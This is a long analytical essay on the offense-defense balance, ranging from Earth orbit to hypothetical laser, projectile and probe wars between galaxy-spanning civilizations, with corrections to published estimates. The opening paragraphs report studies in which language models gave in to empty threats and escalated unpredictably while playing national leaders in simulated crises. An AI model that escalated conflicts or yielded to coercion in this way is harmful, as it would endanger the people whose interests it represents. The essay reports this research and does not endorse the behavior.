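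Some models bargained poorly in early trials. Some seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions before they could test anything else. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. But newer models may not reason much better about these ideas. In April 2026 DiGiovanni reported that the models then available mostly did this poorly even with plenty of background material, though he described this as anecdotal.

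Simulated crises are closer to war. In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of rival nations, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models could not inspect each other's code or bind themselves, and the optimistic argument relies on both abilities. In the surrogate-goal experiment, the threats came from a written scenario, so no rival was looking for ways to exploit the new goal. Mature powers would have had far longer to study each other and could lose real territory.

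## What the offense-defense balance measures

Powers that can't trust a settlement have to arm, and how much they spend depends partly on whether attack or defense is cheaper. The *offense-defense balance* is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of a defender's spending. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to take territory from a defender with $1 million of forces, the balance is 3:1 and defense has the advantage. This definition closely follows the one that Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* proposed for wars over territory.

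The ratio depends on the attacker's goal and on who is fighting. For example, a power can be hard to conquer but easy to sabotage. Writers also use terms like "offense dominant" loosely. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a situation "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. By that standard, even a 2:1 balance in the defender's favor could count as offense dominant.

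### What the ratio leaves out

An advantage from striking first is a separate matter, because it depends on how much a surprise attack would damage existing forces, whatever new forces would cost. Missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground tempt both sides to fire first, but missiles that are easy to shoot down only in flight do not, because they are safe until launched. Similarly, two powers could have a 3:1 balance in favor of defense and still fear a surprise attack if each kept its whole fleet in one port. Robert Jervis, who wrote the founding article on the subject in 1978, treated both questions as parts of the balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) follows Glaser and Kaufmann in separating them.

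The power to destroy is also different from the power to seize. One nuclear missile can wreck a city, and stopping it can cost far more than building it. But it can't occupy the city, and an attacker who wanted the factories would have destroyed them. Conquering a nuclear-armed country is extremely dangerous, because that country can destroy the invader's cities in return. Similarly, a spacefaring power might be able to smash the collectors around a star but not take them over. A rival that only wanted the energy would gain nothing from smashing them, though one that wanted to cripple or extort a competitor might.

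A favorable balance also does not protect a weak power from a much stronger one. Suppose the balance is 3:1, one power has 10 galaxies and its rival has 100. If the smaller power spends 2 galaxies' worth of resources on defense, or 20% of what it has, the larger one can overcome it with 6, or 6% of what it has. Even if the smaller power spent everything on defense, the larger one would need only 30% of its resources.

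### War and the cost of staying safe

The balance affects waste in two ways. Easier attacks make war more tempting, and they also force powers that stay at peace to buy more arms to deter one another. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) use an extension of Fearon's model of deterrence to argue that a shift toward offense doesn't always increase waste.

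In their model, losses are greatest at an intermediate balance between offense and defense. When defense has a large advantage, small arsenals deter attack and peace lasts. As attack becomes easier, each state has to spend more on deterrence, until peace breaks down. Beyond that point, a further shift toward offense reduces losses. Wars end sooner, and states arm less for them because being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army.

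In an invented example, two equal powers each have an income of 100. With a strong defensive advantage, each spends 2 on arms and keeps 98. With a middling balance, each spends 30 and keeps 70. With a strong offensive advantage, they fight one short war that destroys 10% of their combined 200, and the winner takes the remaining 180 and disarms. Each power has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 90 on average.

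One historical example is Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until new weapons and better organization let three successive leaders unify the country around 1600. But when a war is fought to escape the cost of arms, the gain can disappear if the winner has to stay armed. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, and rank a strong defensive advantage or a voluntary federation above conquest.

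### Why a defensive advantage can still be expensive

When defense has a tenfold advantage (a balance of 10:1), a power must spend 10% of its resources to be safe from one equal rival that puts all its resources into an attack. To be safe from nine such rivals attacking together, it must spend 90%. At 100:1, the figures are 1% and 9%.

A defender must spend even more when the attacker can choose its target. Suppose a defender owns 20 bases that can't help each other, and an attacker with 10 units of force could strike any of them. If the balance favors defense 10:1, each base needs one unit to hold out, so the defender must buy 20 units, twice as many as the attacker.

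The United States had little reason to fear conquest in the 1960s, but it spent heavily to deter a nuclear attack. McGuire's *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* puts the direct cost of US strategic forces at about $45 billion for fiscal years 1962 to 1966, a little over 1% of national output. With support and research, the total was above $60 billion.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

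Saying "the balance is 3:1" suggests that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million will offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this scaling often doesn't hold. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as good. In 1940 Germany avoided the Maginot Line, France's fortifications on its eastern border, by going through Belgium. Cost was one reason the French hadn't extended the line, so an equal increase in both sides' spending might have favored France.

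One model of an invasion has a border with 10 points where an attack could come. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at as few points as possible, with a limit of one unit per point, and loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. If each side has one unit, the attacker meets only a tenth of a unit at its chosen point and gets 0.8 of a unit through.

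The model of cyberattacks is similar. A system has 10 unknown flaws, both sides search for them at random, and the attacker can exploit the flaws that only it has found. The table shows what the attacker achieves when both sides invest equally.

| Units invested by each side | Invading force that breaks through | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
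| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, when each side spends more, the attacker benefits at first by finding gaps that the defender hasn't covered. With enough spending, the defender covers every gap. Automated tools that find flaws faster would have the same effect, helping attackers first and defenders later, provided the defenders could find flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Defenders would also benefit if everyone's tools tended to find the same flaws.

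Missile defense probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 200 out of 1,000. Doubling both arsenals doubles the number that get through. The defender also can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since they could hover in place and each destroy several attackers.

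In the invasion model, a defender becomes safe by putting more troops at each point, but a power that settles new territory also has more points to guard. If the border and both armies double together, the number of defenders at each point stays the same and twice as many invaders get through. Safety in this model depends on wealth per place defended, which expansion alone doesn't raise, so even an immensely rich power may not be safe from invasion.

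### The case against the concept

Critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance. An article from the Cato Institute describes the research as confused about how to measure it and even about its central variables. Some scholars count only technology, while others add geography, military doctrine or nationalism. The choice matters because the same weapon can have different effects depending on how it is used. Germany's tanks favored attack when they advanced ahead of the infantry in independent divisions, but would have favored it much less if they had moved at the infantry's pace. Cogan and Panda conclude in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defenses, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply and keep up production, among other conditions. If all these factors count, it is hard to know the balance before a war has been fought.

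Leaders also misjudge the offense-defense balance, often by expecting attack to be easier than it is. European governments in 1914 failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. Japan in 1937, Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 all began invasions they expected to win quickly, and each turned into years of attrition. These cases can't show how often leaders misjudge the balance, because those who correctly judged that an attack would fail usually didn't launch one.

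Another objection is that the balance has little to do with whether wars happen. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. It found that technology sometimes favors offense or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of this had little effect on the likelihood of war. If this is right, the balance matters less for the chance of war, but it could still determine how much a power has to spend to be safe.

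### Does Earth orbit favor attack?

Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit today. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman makes the case for attackers by comparing the cost of a weapon with the cost of a single satellite. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Goodman puts the cost ratio at 1:4 in the attacker's favor and calls that conservative. He also notes that a GPS satellite costs about $497 million, while a $420 radio can jam a nearby drone's GPS signal.

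The argument that defense has the advantage rests on the cost of disabling a whole satellite service. Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, estimates that each satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network costs $1.84 million, including launch, while the type of missile used to shoot down a satellite in 2008 costs $9.5 million. Starlink had 3,271 satellites when he wrote, and SpaceX has launched thousands more since. At his prices, shooting down all 3,271 would have required $31 billion in missiles, while replacing them would have cost about $6 billion. Losing one satellite would hardly matter, because users would connect to another. Townsend (2020) also expected the balance to shift toward defense as more constellations were launched.

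Both writers rely on the same shootdown but reach opposite answers, mainly because they choose different targets. Goodman's cost estimate includes the whole operation and Van Son's only the missile, but swapping the estimates would strengthen both arguments. A network of a few dozen expensive satellites, such as GPS, is a good target for missiles, whereas a network of several thousand cheap satellites is a bad one. Goodman counts falling launch costs as a gain for attackers, who can put weapons into orbit more cheaply, but lower launch costs also make it cheaper to replace lost satellites.

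Neither calculation quite matches the definition of the balance, which compares the attacker's spending with what the defender spends on protection. Most of the money spent on a satellite goes toward what it does, not toward protecting it. Van Son's calculation comes closer because spare satellites do protect the service, but it leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. The Mitchell Institute (2025) warns that China and Russia can also threaten ground stations and communication links, which more satellites wouldn't necessarily protect. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once, which would make the price of one missile per satellite irrelevant.

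Other arguments for attack are about initiative. Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) argues that defenders in orbit have no cover, fortified positions or nearby bases, so the side that seizes the initiative has the advantage. It recommends defending by immediate counterattack. Small Wars Journal (2025) similarly argues that an attacker can choose when and where to fight. The lack of cover could make defense more expensive, but the value of moving first is a separate question. Large constellations reduce that value because a surprise attack would have too many targets.

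All of these calculations concern destroying or disabling satellites, so they provide little evidence about conquest. In 2021 China's SJ-21 spacecraft attached itself to a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a disposal orbit. The same maneuver might work against a rival's satellite. Goodman discusses it as a possible weapon but gives no figures for what capturing a satellite would cost.

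## War between galaxies

Military writers disagree about whether attack or defense has the advantage in Earth orbit. Between galaxies, the defender should have a clearer advantage, because an attacker has to cross millions of light years and aim with information that is millions of years old. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analyzed a war between two galaxy-spanning civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Millidge assumed that they had roughly equal resources, had invented everything useful and couldn't break any known physical law. Millidge concluded that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than its attacker, and that the attacker would use more than it could hope to gain. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis in a 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours and inferred that little of the universe would be wasted in the long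 run.

The argument combines checkable physics with guesses about strategy that nobody can verify. Some of the physics needs correcting, and the corrections make fixed targets look even more vulnerable than Millidge thought, and guided projectiles harder to stop.

### Lasers

A galaxy-spanning civilization could use its Dyson swarms to power lasers and aim them all at one place in the other galaxy. Intergalactic space is so empty that almost no light would be lost. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. Neighbors couldn't treat the lasers as proof of hostility, since the same equipment could send power or push ships. Plans for much smaller lasers already raise this problem. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) reports a calculation by Adam Hibberd that a 10-kilometer array built to push spacecraft might have to be 70 times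 as far from Earth as the Sun is to be safe.

Every laser beam spreads, however good its optics. Lubin (2016), in *The Search for Directed Intelligence*, gives a rule for a square array of lasers that act as one:

spot width = 2 × wavelength × distance / array width

The table applies this to infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometer, sent from Andromeda to the Milky Way. The last column assumes a total power of 10³⁵ watts, the figure Millidge uses, which equals the output of about 260 million Suns.

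| Width of each laser array | Width of the spot | Brightness, compared with sunlight at Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 47 billion km | 42,000 times |
| 1,000 km | 47 million km | 42 billion times |
| 100 million km | 470 km | 4 × 10²⁰ times |

To focus light on a spot a few hundred kilometers wide, as Millidge wanted, the arrays would have to be at least half as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge thought thousands of kilometers would be enough, but Millidge's own figure for telescopes supports the larger size. A network of telescopes would have to span about 100 times the Earth-Sun distance to make out an object 1 kilometer wide in Andromeda, and the same limit applies to light sent the other way.

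A Dyson swarm as far from its star as Mercury is from the Sun would be about 116 million kilometers wide. If all its lasers kept their waves in step, it could focus on a spot 410 kilometers across, but gaps between the lasers would send most of the light outside that spot. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025) calculates that among arrays only meters wide, sparse ones produce beams that spread 5 to 8 times as much as an ideal beam, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times for dense ones.

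An attacker with this much power hardly needs a tight focus. Tearing Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which a perfectly focused beam would deliver in about 2 milliseconds. Millidge and Wiblin both say it would take microseconds. If the attacker had only 1,000-kilometer arrays, Earth would catch less than a ten-millionth of the light but would still come apart in eight or nine hours. The first second would bring enough energy to boil away the oceans on the side facing the beam.

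*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that lasers are useless between galaxies because a 1-kilometer laser would light up a region about 3 light years wide. That width is roughly a thousand times too large, so it understates the beam's intensity by a factor of about a million. *Search for Astrophysical Nanosecond Optical Transients with TAIGA-HiSCORE Array* (2021) puts the spot from a 1-kilometer green laser at about 100 million kilometers wide after 10,000 light years, and scaling that up to intergalactic distances agrees with the table. The anonymous website *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* correctly states that Millidge neglected beam spreading, but the arrays it proposes are about a thousand times wider than necessary.

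### Aiming at the distant past

The attacker's main difficulty is aiming. It sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. To hit a Dyson swarm 116 million kilometers wide, it must know the star's sideways speed to within about 0.4 millimeters per second. Telescopes on the scale Millidge describes could measure speeds that precisely, but the attacker would also have to predict how other stars would change that speed. A Sun-like star passing 3 light years away at 30 kilometers per second changes a star's speed by about 0.3 meters per second, so the attacker would need to calculate such changes to about one part in a thousand.

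If an attacker could predict exactly where a galaxy's stars would be, an unprepared galaxy would be almost defenseless. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a swarm built from half the mass of Mercury. Vaporizing that much iron takes about 10³⁰ joules. If each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars had such a swarm, a 10³⁵-watt beam could destroy all the swarms in about 40 days of firing, and almost none would have any warning. If the attacker could predict the stars' speeds only to within 1 meter per second, it would have to cover an area 7 million times larger for each star, and destroying all the swarms would take about 760,000 years. A defender might create that uncertainty on purpose by using a mirror to move its star. A mirror reflecting half of a Sun-like star's light could push the star about half a light year off course in 5 million years, though the attacker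 might see the mirror and allow for it.

Even a successful strike wouldn't end the war. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines starting with one square kilometer of solar panels could dismantle Mercury and build a swarm in 31 years. Survivors could therefore rebuild long before the attacker saw the damage. But they would rebuild around the same stars, so the attacker could schedule another 40 days of firing every few decades.

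Millidge's main remedy is to leave the stars. The defender would extract the stars' hydrogen and distribute it as fusion fuel among billions of habitats that change course at random. The physics strongly supports this. A habitat that changes its speed by 100 meters per second ends up as much as 1.7 light years from where the attacker expects it after 5 million years. The whole 10³⁵-watt beam, spread over a circle of that radius, would have only a tenth the intensity of sunlight at Earth. The maneuver adds about 5,000 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, roughly the energy needed to lift the habitat 500 meters on Earth. A change of 1 meter per second would not be enough, because the beam could cover the smaller circle at more than 900 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth.

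The attacker could instead sweep the entire galaxy. If destroying a habitat takes a million watts per square meter for an hour, a 10³⁵-watt beam would need about 800 million years to cover a disk 100,000 light years wide. A habitat behind a mirror that reflected 99% of the laser light would survive a beam up to 100 times as bright. Dispersal also slows computing in peacetime.

Millidge also suggests hiding important machinery behind a black hole. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* points out that this would work badly, because a black hole bends passing light inward and would focus a wide beam on part of the space behind it.

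### Projectiles that can steer

To hit a target that moves unpredictably, an attacker needs a weapon that can search for it on arrival. A *relativistic projectile* is an object thrown at a large fraction of light speed to destroy by impact. It could survey the defender's galaxy as it approached, pick out a habitat and steer toward it.

At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 28 megatons of TNT. Launching it would take at least that much energy, or twice as much at the 50% efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. This is a small amount of energy on a galactic scale, since the output of a single Sun-like star could launch more than a million tons every second.

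The defender gets a warning because the projectile is slower than light. The projectile takes 2.78 million years to arrive, while the light from its launch takes 2.5 million, so the warning is about 278,000 years. (Wiblin says 250,000.) At 99% of light speed, the warning falls to 25,000 years. In Millidge's war plan, the first projectiles and the first laser beams arrive together, so the projectiles would have to leave about 278,000 years before the lasers fired. A defender that spotted their launch would still get the full warning. An attacker that wanted complete surprise would have to hide the launches or use only lasers.

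Hiding the projectiles in flight is easier. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, propose detecting fast ships by the cosmic background radiation they scatter, but drag from that radiation is negligible at 90% of light speed and matters only much closer to light speed. Gas is more likely to reveal a projectile. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* puts the density of gas between galaxies at about one ten-millionth of an atom per cubic centimeter, compared with one atom inside a galaxy. If a projectile absorbed all the energy of its collisions and radiated it from its front, its temperature would be about 20 kelvin between galaxies and about 1,200 kelvin inside one. Millidge's defender would therefore place telescopes and outposts far outside the galaxy and spread dust along likely approaches to damage incoming weapons and make them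 glow.

Millidge and Wiblin argue that once the defender finds a projectile, deflecting it takes little energy, because a small push makes it miss. If a projectile is one light year from Earth, heading for its center and due to arrive in 1.1 years, a sideways speed of 0.18 meters per second is enough to make it miss. A laser could provide that speed by boiling off a little of the projectile's surface. This would take about 3,000 joules per kilogram of projectile, less than a trillionth of the launch energy.

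But a projectile that can find a moving habitat can also correct its course. If a tenth of its mass were fuel for the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, it could change its sideways speed by about 1,200 kilometers per second, far more than it needs to cancel a push of 0.18 meters per second. The defender has to blind it, break its engines or vaporize it. Vaporizing iron takes about 8 million joules per kilogram, a tiny fraction of the launch energy. The vapor keeps moving at nearly the same speed, but if the laser hits the projectile a light year out, the cloud spreads so widely that almost all of it misses.

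Hitting the projectile is the harder problem. At 90% of light speed, it follows close behind its own light, so when a defender at the target sees it 10 light hours away, it is only 1 light hour away. A laser fired at that moment meets it about half a light hour from the target, more than 10 hours after the light the defender saw left the projectile. If the projectile has changed its sideways speed by up to 1 kilometer per second since then, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 38,000 kilometers. If it weighs one ton and presents one square meter to the laser, covering the whole circle with enough light to vaporize it would take tens of thousands of times the energy the attacker used to launch it.

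Outposts near the projectile's path restore the defender's advantage. An outpost a light second away would have to cover a circle only about 2 kilometers in radius, which would take well under a thousandth of the launch energy. But an attacker can choose its direction of approach, so the defender would need outposts on all sides. Spacing them 2 light seconds apart on a sphere 1 light hour from the target would take about 40 million. Habitats close together could share one sphere, though that would undo some of their dispersal. It might take fewer resources to blind the projectile, which requires much less light, and then move the habitat out of its way.

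Millidge's defender relies on lasers powered by Dyson swarms to stop projectiles, but the swarms are also the fixed targets that the attacker's lasers would hit first. Mobile lasers running on stored fusion fuel would be safer, but each would have far less power than a star provides.

### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy targets but cannot occupy territory. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker therefore bombards the other galaxy for millions of years, mostly without seeing the results, and then sends ships to settle the damaged regions. The ships would be small machines that build copies of themselves from local material. Once established, they could build their own lasers and fire on targets hundreds or thousands of light years away instead of millions.

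Unlike projectiles, these ships have to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion rocket would need to weigh 20 kilograms to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest from half of light speed, and 13,600 kilograms from 80%. Wiblin greatly understates the problem by describing the equipment for slowing down as "basically the same amount again" as the equipment for speeding up. Stopping a 500-ton replicator from 80% of light speed with the same engine would take a ship of more than 200 million tons.

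*Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* emphasizes that the result also depends heavily on how fast the exhaust leaves the engine. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio between the starting and final masses, so the 13,600-kilogram ship would grow to about 6 million tons.

Millidge adds that the braking rocket would point its exhaust at the defender and act as a beacon for thousands of years. This is a serious problem for a large fleet but less so for small probes. If the 13,600-kilogram ship braked for a century, its engine would average 1.4 billion watts, about as much as one large power station.

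A ship could also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas in space. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) reviews several designs. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) finds that magnetic sails lose effectiveness as the ship slows, so slowing to ordinary orbital speed takes a long time. A sail and replicator weighing 1 kilogram together would release about 19 million watts if they slowed from 80% of light speed over a century, far less than the rocket would. Nobody knows whether a sail could be that light. Armstrong and Sandberg left magnetic sails out of their estimates to be cautious, so the mass of braking fuel is a poor reason to rule out invasion.

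Dust would not stop many probes on the way either. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a probe with a cross-section of 1 square centimeter has less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a dangerous grain between Andromeda and the Milky Way, even at 99% of light speed.

### Too many probes to stop

Because probes take little energy to launch, an attacker can attempt a *saturation attack*, sending more than the defender can handle. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers a million self-replicating probes facing a defense that stops each one with a probability of 99.9999%. There is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and a single survivor could multiply. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching a million 15-ton fusion probes at 80% of light speed takes about 5 seconds of the Sun's output. Launching a trillion would take less than two months of output,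 and no plausible barrier around a galaxy could stop them all.

A probe that lands in an occupied galaxy still has to multiply without being noticed. If 99.99% of a trillion probes were stopped on the way in, 100 million would land. To leave only one survivor on average, the defenders would have to destroy the rest before they made copies. This might be feasible, because replicators give off heat and take time to copy themselves. A conservative design from 1980, which Armstrong and Sandberg cite, would have taken 500 years. A defender with machines near every useful source of material could find it long before then. A defender that watched only the edge of the galaxy probably couldn't, so the defense depends on watching the whole galaxy at all times.

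The attacker's own probes could also become a threat to it. If each copy has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, only 37% of the probes will match the original after 1,000 generations. Some of the altered probes might stop attacking and only multiply, leaving the attacker with a new rival instead of a conquered galaxy.

### Whether conquest could pay

Millidge's claim that war would take more resources than it could gain doesn't follow from the defender's advantage alone. Suppose an attacker spends 10% of its galaxy's output on war for 10 million years, which adds up to a million years of output. If it wins an equal galaxy and uses it for a billion years, the prize is a thousand times what it spent. Leaving aside damage from retaliation, a patient, risk-neutral attacker would gain on average if its chance of success were above one in 1,000. Bombardment wouldn't destroy much of the prize, because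 most of the hydrogen and metal would still be there.

Wiblin argues that an AI that wants only to make paperclips, for example, would make more of them by staying at home than by invading. On these figures, that is true only if the invasion is almost certain to fail. Failure may be that likely, but neither Millidge nor Wiblin estimates the odds.

The threat of retaliation makes attacking even riskier. Millidge's defender keeps hidden factories and weapons in reserve so that it can bombard the attacker's galaxy in return. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) applies Cold War deterrence to civilizations in different star systems. An attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them, destroy the victim's ability to strike back and avoid punishment by anyone else who sees the attack. If it is 95% sure of succeeding at each, there is still an 18.5% chance that it will be attacked in return.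 That could be fatal for a civilization on one planet. A galaxy-spanning attacker that had dispersed its habitats would have much less to fear, so the threat would deter it less.

Millidge recognizes that an attack would be more likely if the defender were young, or careless enough to keep its industry around stars. Humanity is an extreme example, since Earth's orbit is easy to predict and a civilization in another galaxy might be able to see forests on its surface. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot a probe without stealth, coming at 12% of light speed, only 12 to 24 hours before impact. Millidge is somewhat reassured that life on Earth has been visible for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed it. That is weak evidence about attackers who would act only against technology, because signs of human industry have traveled just a few hundred light years.

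The third exception is an attacker that hates the other civilization or its values. It could keep bombarding that civilization indefinitely without expecting to gain territory. Wiblin suggests that it could get most of what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating, though each offer and its reply would take 5 million years in total to travel between these two galaxies. A long war would also be visible to other civilizations, which might intervene against the attacker.

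### Unequal, divided or surprised

*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* calls Millidge's argument circular because it begins with two equal powers. That is too harsh, since equal powers are a fair test of whether defense takes fewer resources than attack. But real neighbors could be very unequal, and a defensive advantage doesn't protect a small power from a much larger one. Even if an attacker had to spend 100 times as much as the defender, a power with 1,000 galaxies could overcome a single galaxy that spent 5% of its output on defense. The attack would take only 0.5% of the larger power's output, if enough of its galaxies were close by.

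The defending galaxy may be divided among several powers. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) simulates civilizations that arise at different times and places in the Milky Way, and finds that no single culture comes to dominate all of them. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) explores when such civilizations would form one group or several. These simulations concern separate alien species. A galaxy settled by copies of one AI system might stay more united, although a message takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A faction on the side nearest the invader might refuse to help build outposts that protect everyone, or might help the invader in exchange for territory. Disunity would hurt the attacker too, because it would have to keep millions of star systems committed to one war for millions of years.

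Millidge sets aside faster-than-light travel and other unknown physics, which could help either side. A wormhole carried by a probe would let an attacker send reinforcements at once, but a defender with its own wormholes could move forces just as quickly. The analysis also covers only physical weapons, which is a more immediate gap. Millidge expects advanced civilizations to be secure against hacking and against messages designed to change their values, but offers little support for this. Such messages would travel at light speed and take almost no resources to send. If they could convert even one in a billion galaxies, sending them might be a better use of resources than any fleet.

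### Whether little would be wasted

Wiblin assumes that mature civilizations are very hard to dislodge, and infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it and that war will use up few of the universe's resources. Some also expect civilizations to settle empty galaxies to protect themselves. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that probes could travel to Andromeda at about a tenth of light speed, and that this would push civilizations to colonize every galaxy they could reach "as a defensive measure".

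The physics gives Wiblin's conclusion some support. Dispersed habitats can evade lasers using almost no energy, and an invader would struggle to build up from nothing in a galaxy full of machines monitoring for intruders. The case is weaker for guided projectiles, because the defender's advantage depends on having outposts nearly everywhere.

Defense could still take a lot of resources, even if galaxies are hard to conquer. A galaxy is hard to conquer only if its owner has already dispersed its industry, built its sensors and outposts, and prepared to retaliate. The owner has to keep all of this working in peacetime, because a laser attack gives no warning. Millidge expects a prepared defender to survive a bombardment by devoting a fairly small share of its resources to defense, but does not calculate that share. If that share were 5% everywhere, defense would use up the equivalent of a billion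 of the cosmic endowment's 20 billion galaxies, even if there were no wars.

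## War within a galaxy or a solar system

Defenders have an advantage between galaxies mainly because the attacker's information is old. If the two sides are a distance d apart and light travels at speed c, the attacker sees its target as it was d/c ago, and its beam takes another d/c to arrive. A target that changes its speed by v just after that light leaves could be anywhere in a circle of radius 2dv/c when the beam arrives. Cutting the distance by a factor of ten cuts the circle's area by a factor of a hundred, so the attacker needs a hundredth of the power to cover it.

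| Distance between the sides | Age of the information when a beam hits | How far a target strays after changing speed by 100 m/s | Warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next galaxy, 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1.7 light years | 278,000 years, at 90% of light speed |
| Next star, 5 light years | 10 years | 32 million km | 7 months, at 90% of light speed |
| Earth to Mars, 225 million km on average | 25 minutes | 150 km | 3 months, at 30 km/s |
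| Low Earth orbit, 1,000 km | 7 milliseconds | 0.7 m | 100 seconds, at 10 km/s |

These figures ignore gravity, and the warnings assume that the target sees the launch. A laser gives no warning at any distance.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Eternity in six hours*, told 80,000 Hours that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others, though he called all of this very unclear. Earth orbit is dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast, while somebody on Mars would have months to get out of a missile's way. Once powers can cross interstellar space, they can easily reach every part of a solar system, and he doubts that several hostile parties could share one. A war across a whole galaxy might again take too long to set up.

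### Neighboring stars

Sandberg calculated that lasers on a Dyson swarm could boil planets many light years away. A planet is an easy target because its orbit is predictable. From 5 light years away, arrays only 10 kilometers wide could keep their whole beam on Earth, and the full output of a Sun-like star would tear the planet apart in about a week. The same beam could vaporize a Dyson swarm made from half of Mercury in about 45 minutes. The collectors could try to dodge, but they are packed so closely around their star that a beam aimed at one would often hit another.

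He thinks people in freely moving spacecraft would be much safer, since the attacker wouldn't know where to aim. If the attacker spread its light over their whole solar system, they would just see a bright star. One star's output, spread over a disk as wide as Neptune's orbit, is indeed only 0.4% as bright as sunlight at Earth. But the attacker could sweep a narrow beam across the disk instead. If a million watts per square meter for an hour is enough to destroy a habitat, one star could power a sweep of the whole disk in 19 years, less than the 31 years Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would need to rebuild a swarm.

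Habitats scattered up to a light year from their star would be far safer, because sweeping a disk that size would take 84 million years. An attacker with good telescopes could target each habitat separately. To be sure of hitting one, it would have to fire for about 8 hours if the habitat had changed its speed by 100 meters per second, or 34 days if it had changed its speed by 1 kilometer per second. Hitting a million habitats that had made the larger change would take 93,000 years.

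Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, discussed the considerations favoring defense and attack in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Weapons moving near light speed explode when they hit dust, and an attacker can send only a little matter compared with what the defender already has there. But a star releases its energy over billions of years, so, as with galaxies, even a very inefficient attack could gain more energy than it uses. In his example, an attacker uses 1,000 years of a star's output to win a star that it then holds for a billion years.

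Shulman adds that defenders might resort to scorched-earth tactics. If they could turn the star into a black hole and quickly extract most of its usable energy, they would have far more to fight with, and the attacker would capture very little. He says he doesn't know which side all this favors. Actually using this defense would be extremely wasteful, since it would consume the resources both sides wanted.

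### Planets and orbits

At shorter range, dodging works only against weak attackers. A laser near Earth would have to cover a circle 300 kilometers wide to be sure of hitting a habitat near Mars that had changed its speed by 100 meters per second. Lighting that circle at a million watts per square meter would take about one five-billionth of the Sun's output, which is far more power than human industry can produce but a tiny fraction of what a Dyson swarm could supply.

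*Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes a similar judgment by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. He thinks giant lasers could hit targets across the inner solar system about as fast as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, but that distances in the outer system and beyond are too great for near-instant strikes.

Two powers that each owned half of one swarm would be in especially great danger. Light crosses a swarm the size of Mercury's orbit in under seven minutes, so either could start burning the other's half almost at once. That supports Sandberg's doubt about hostile parties sharing a system. But the two powers could also talk, trade and inspect each other's equipment with delays of minutes, which neighbors in different star systems can't do. A solar system is probably the scale at which attack is easiest relative to the prize, and one of the easiest at which to enforce a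 treaty.

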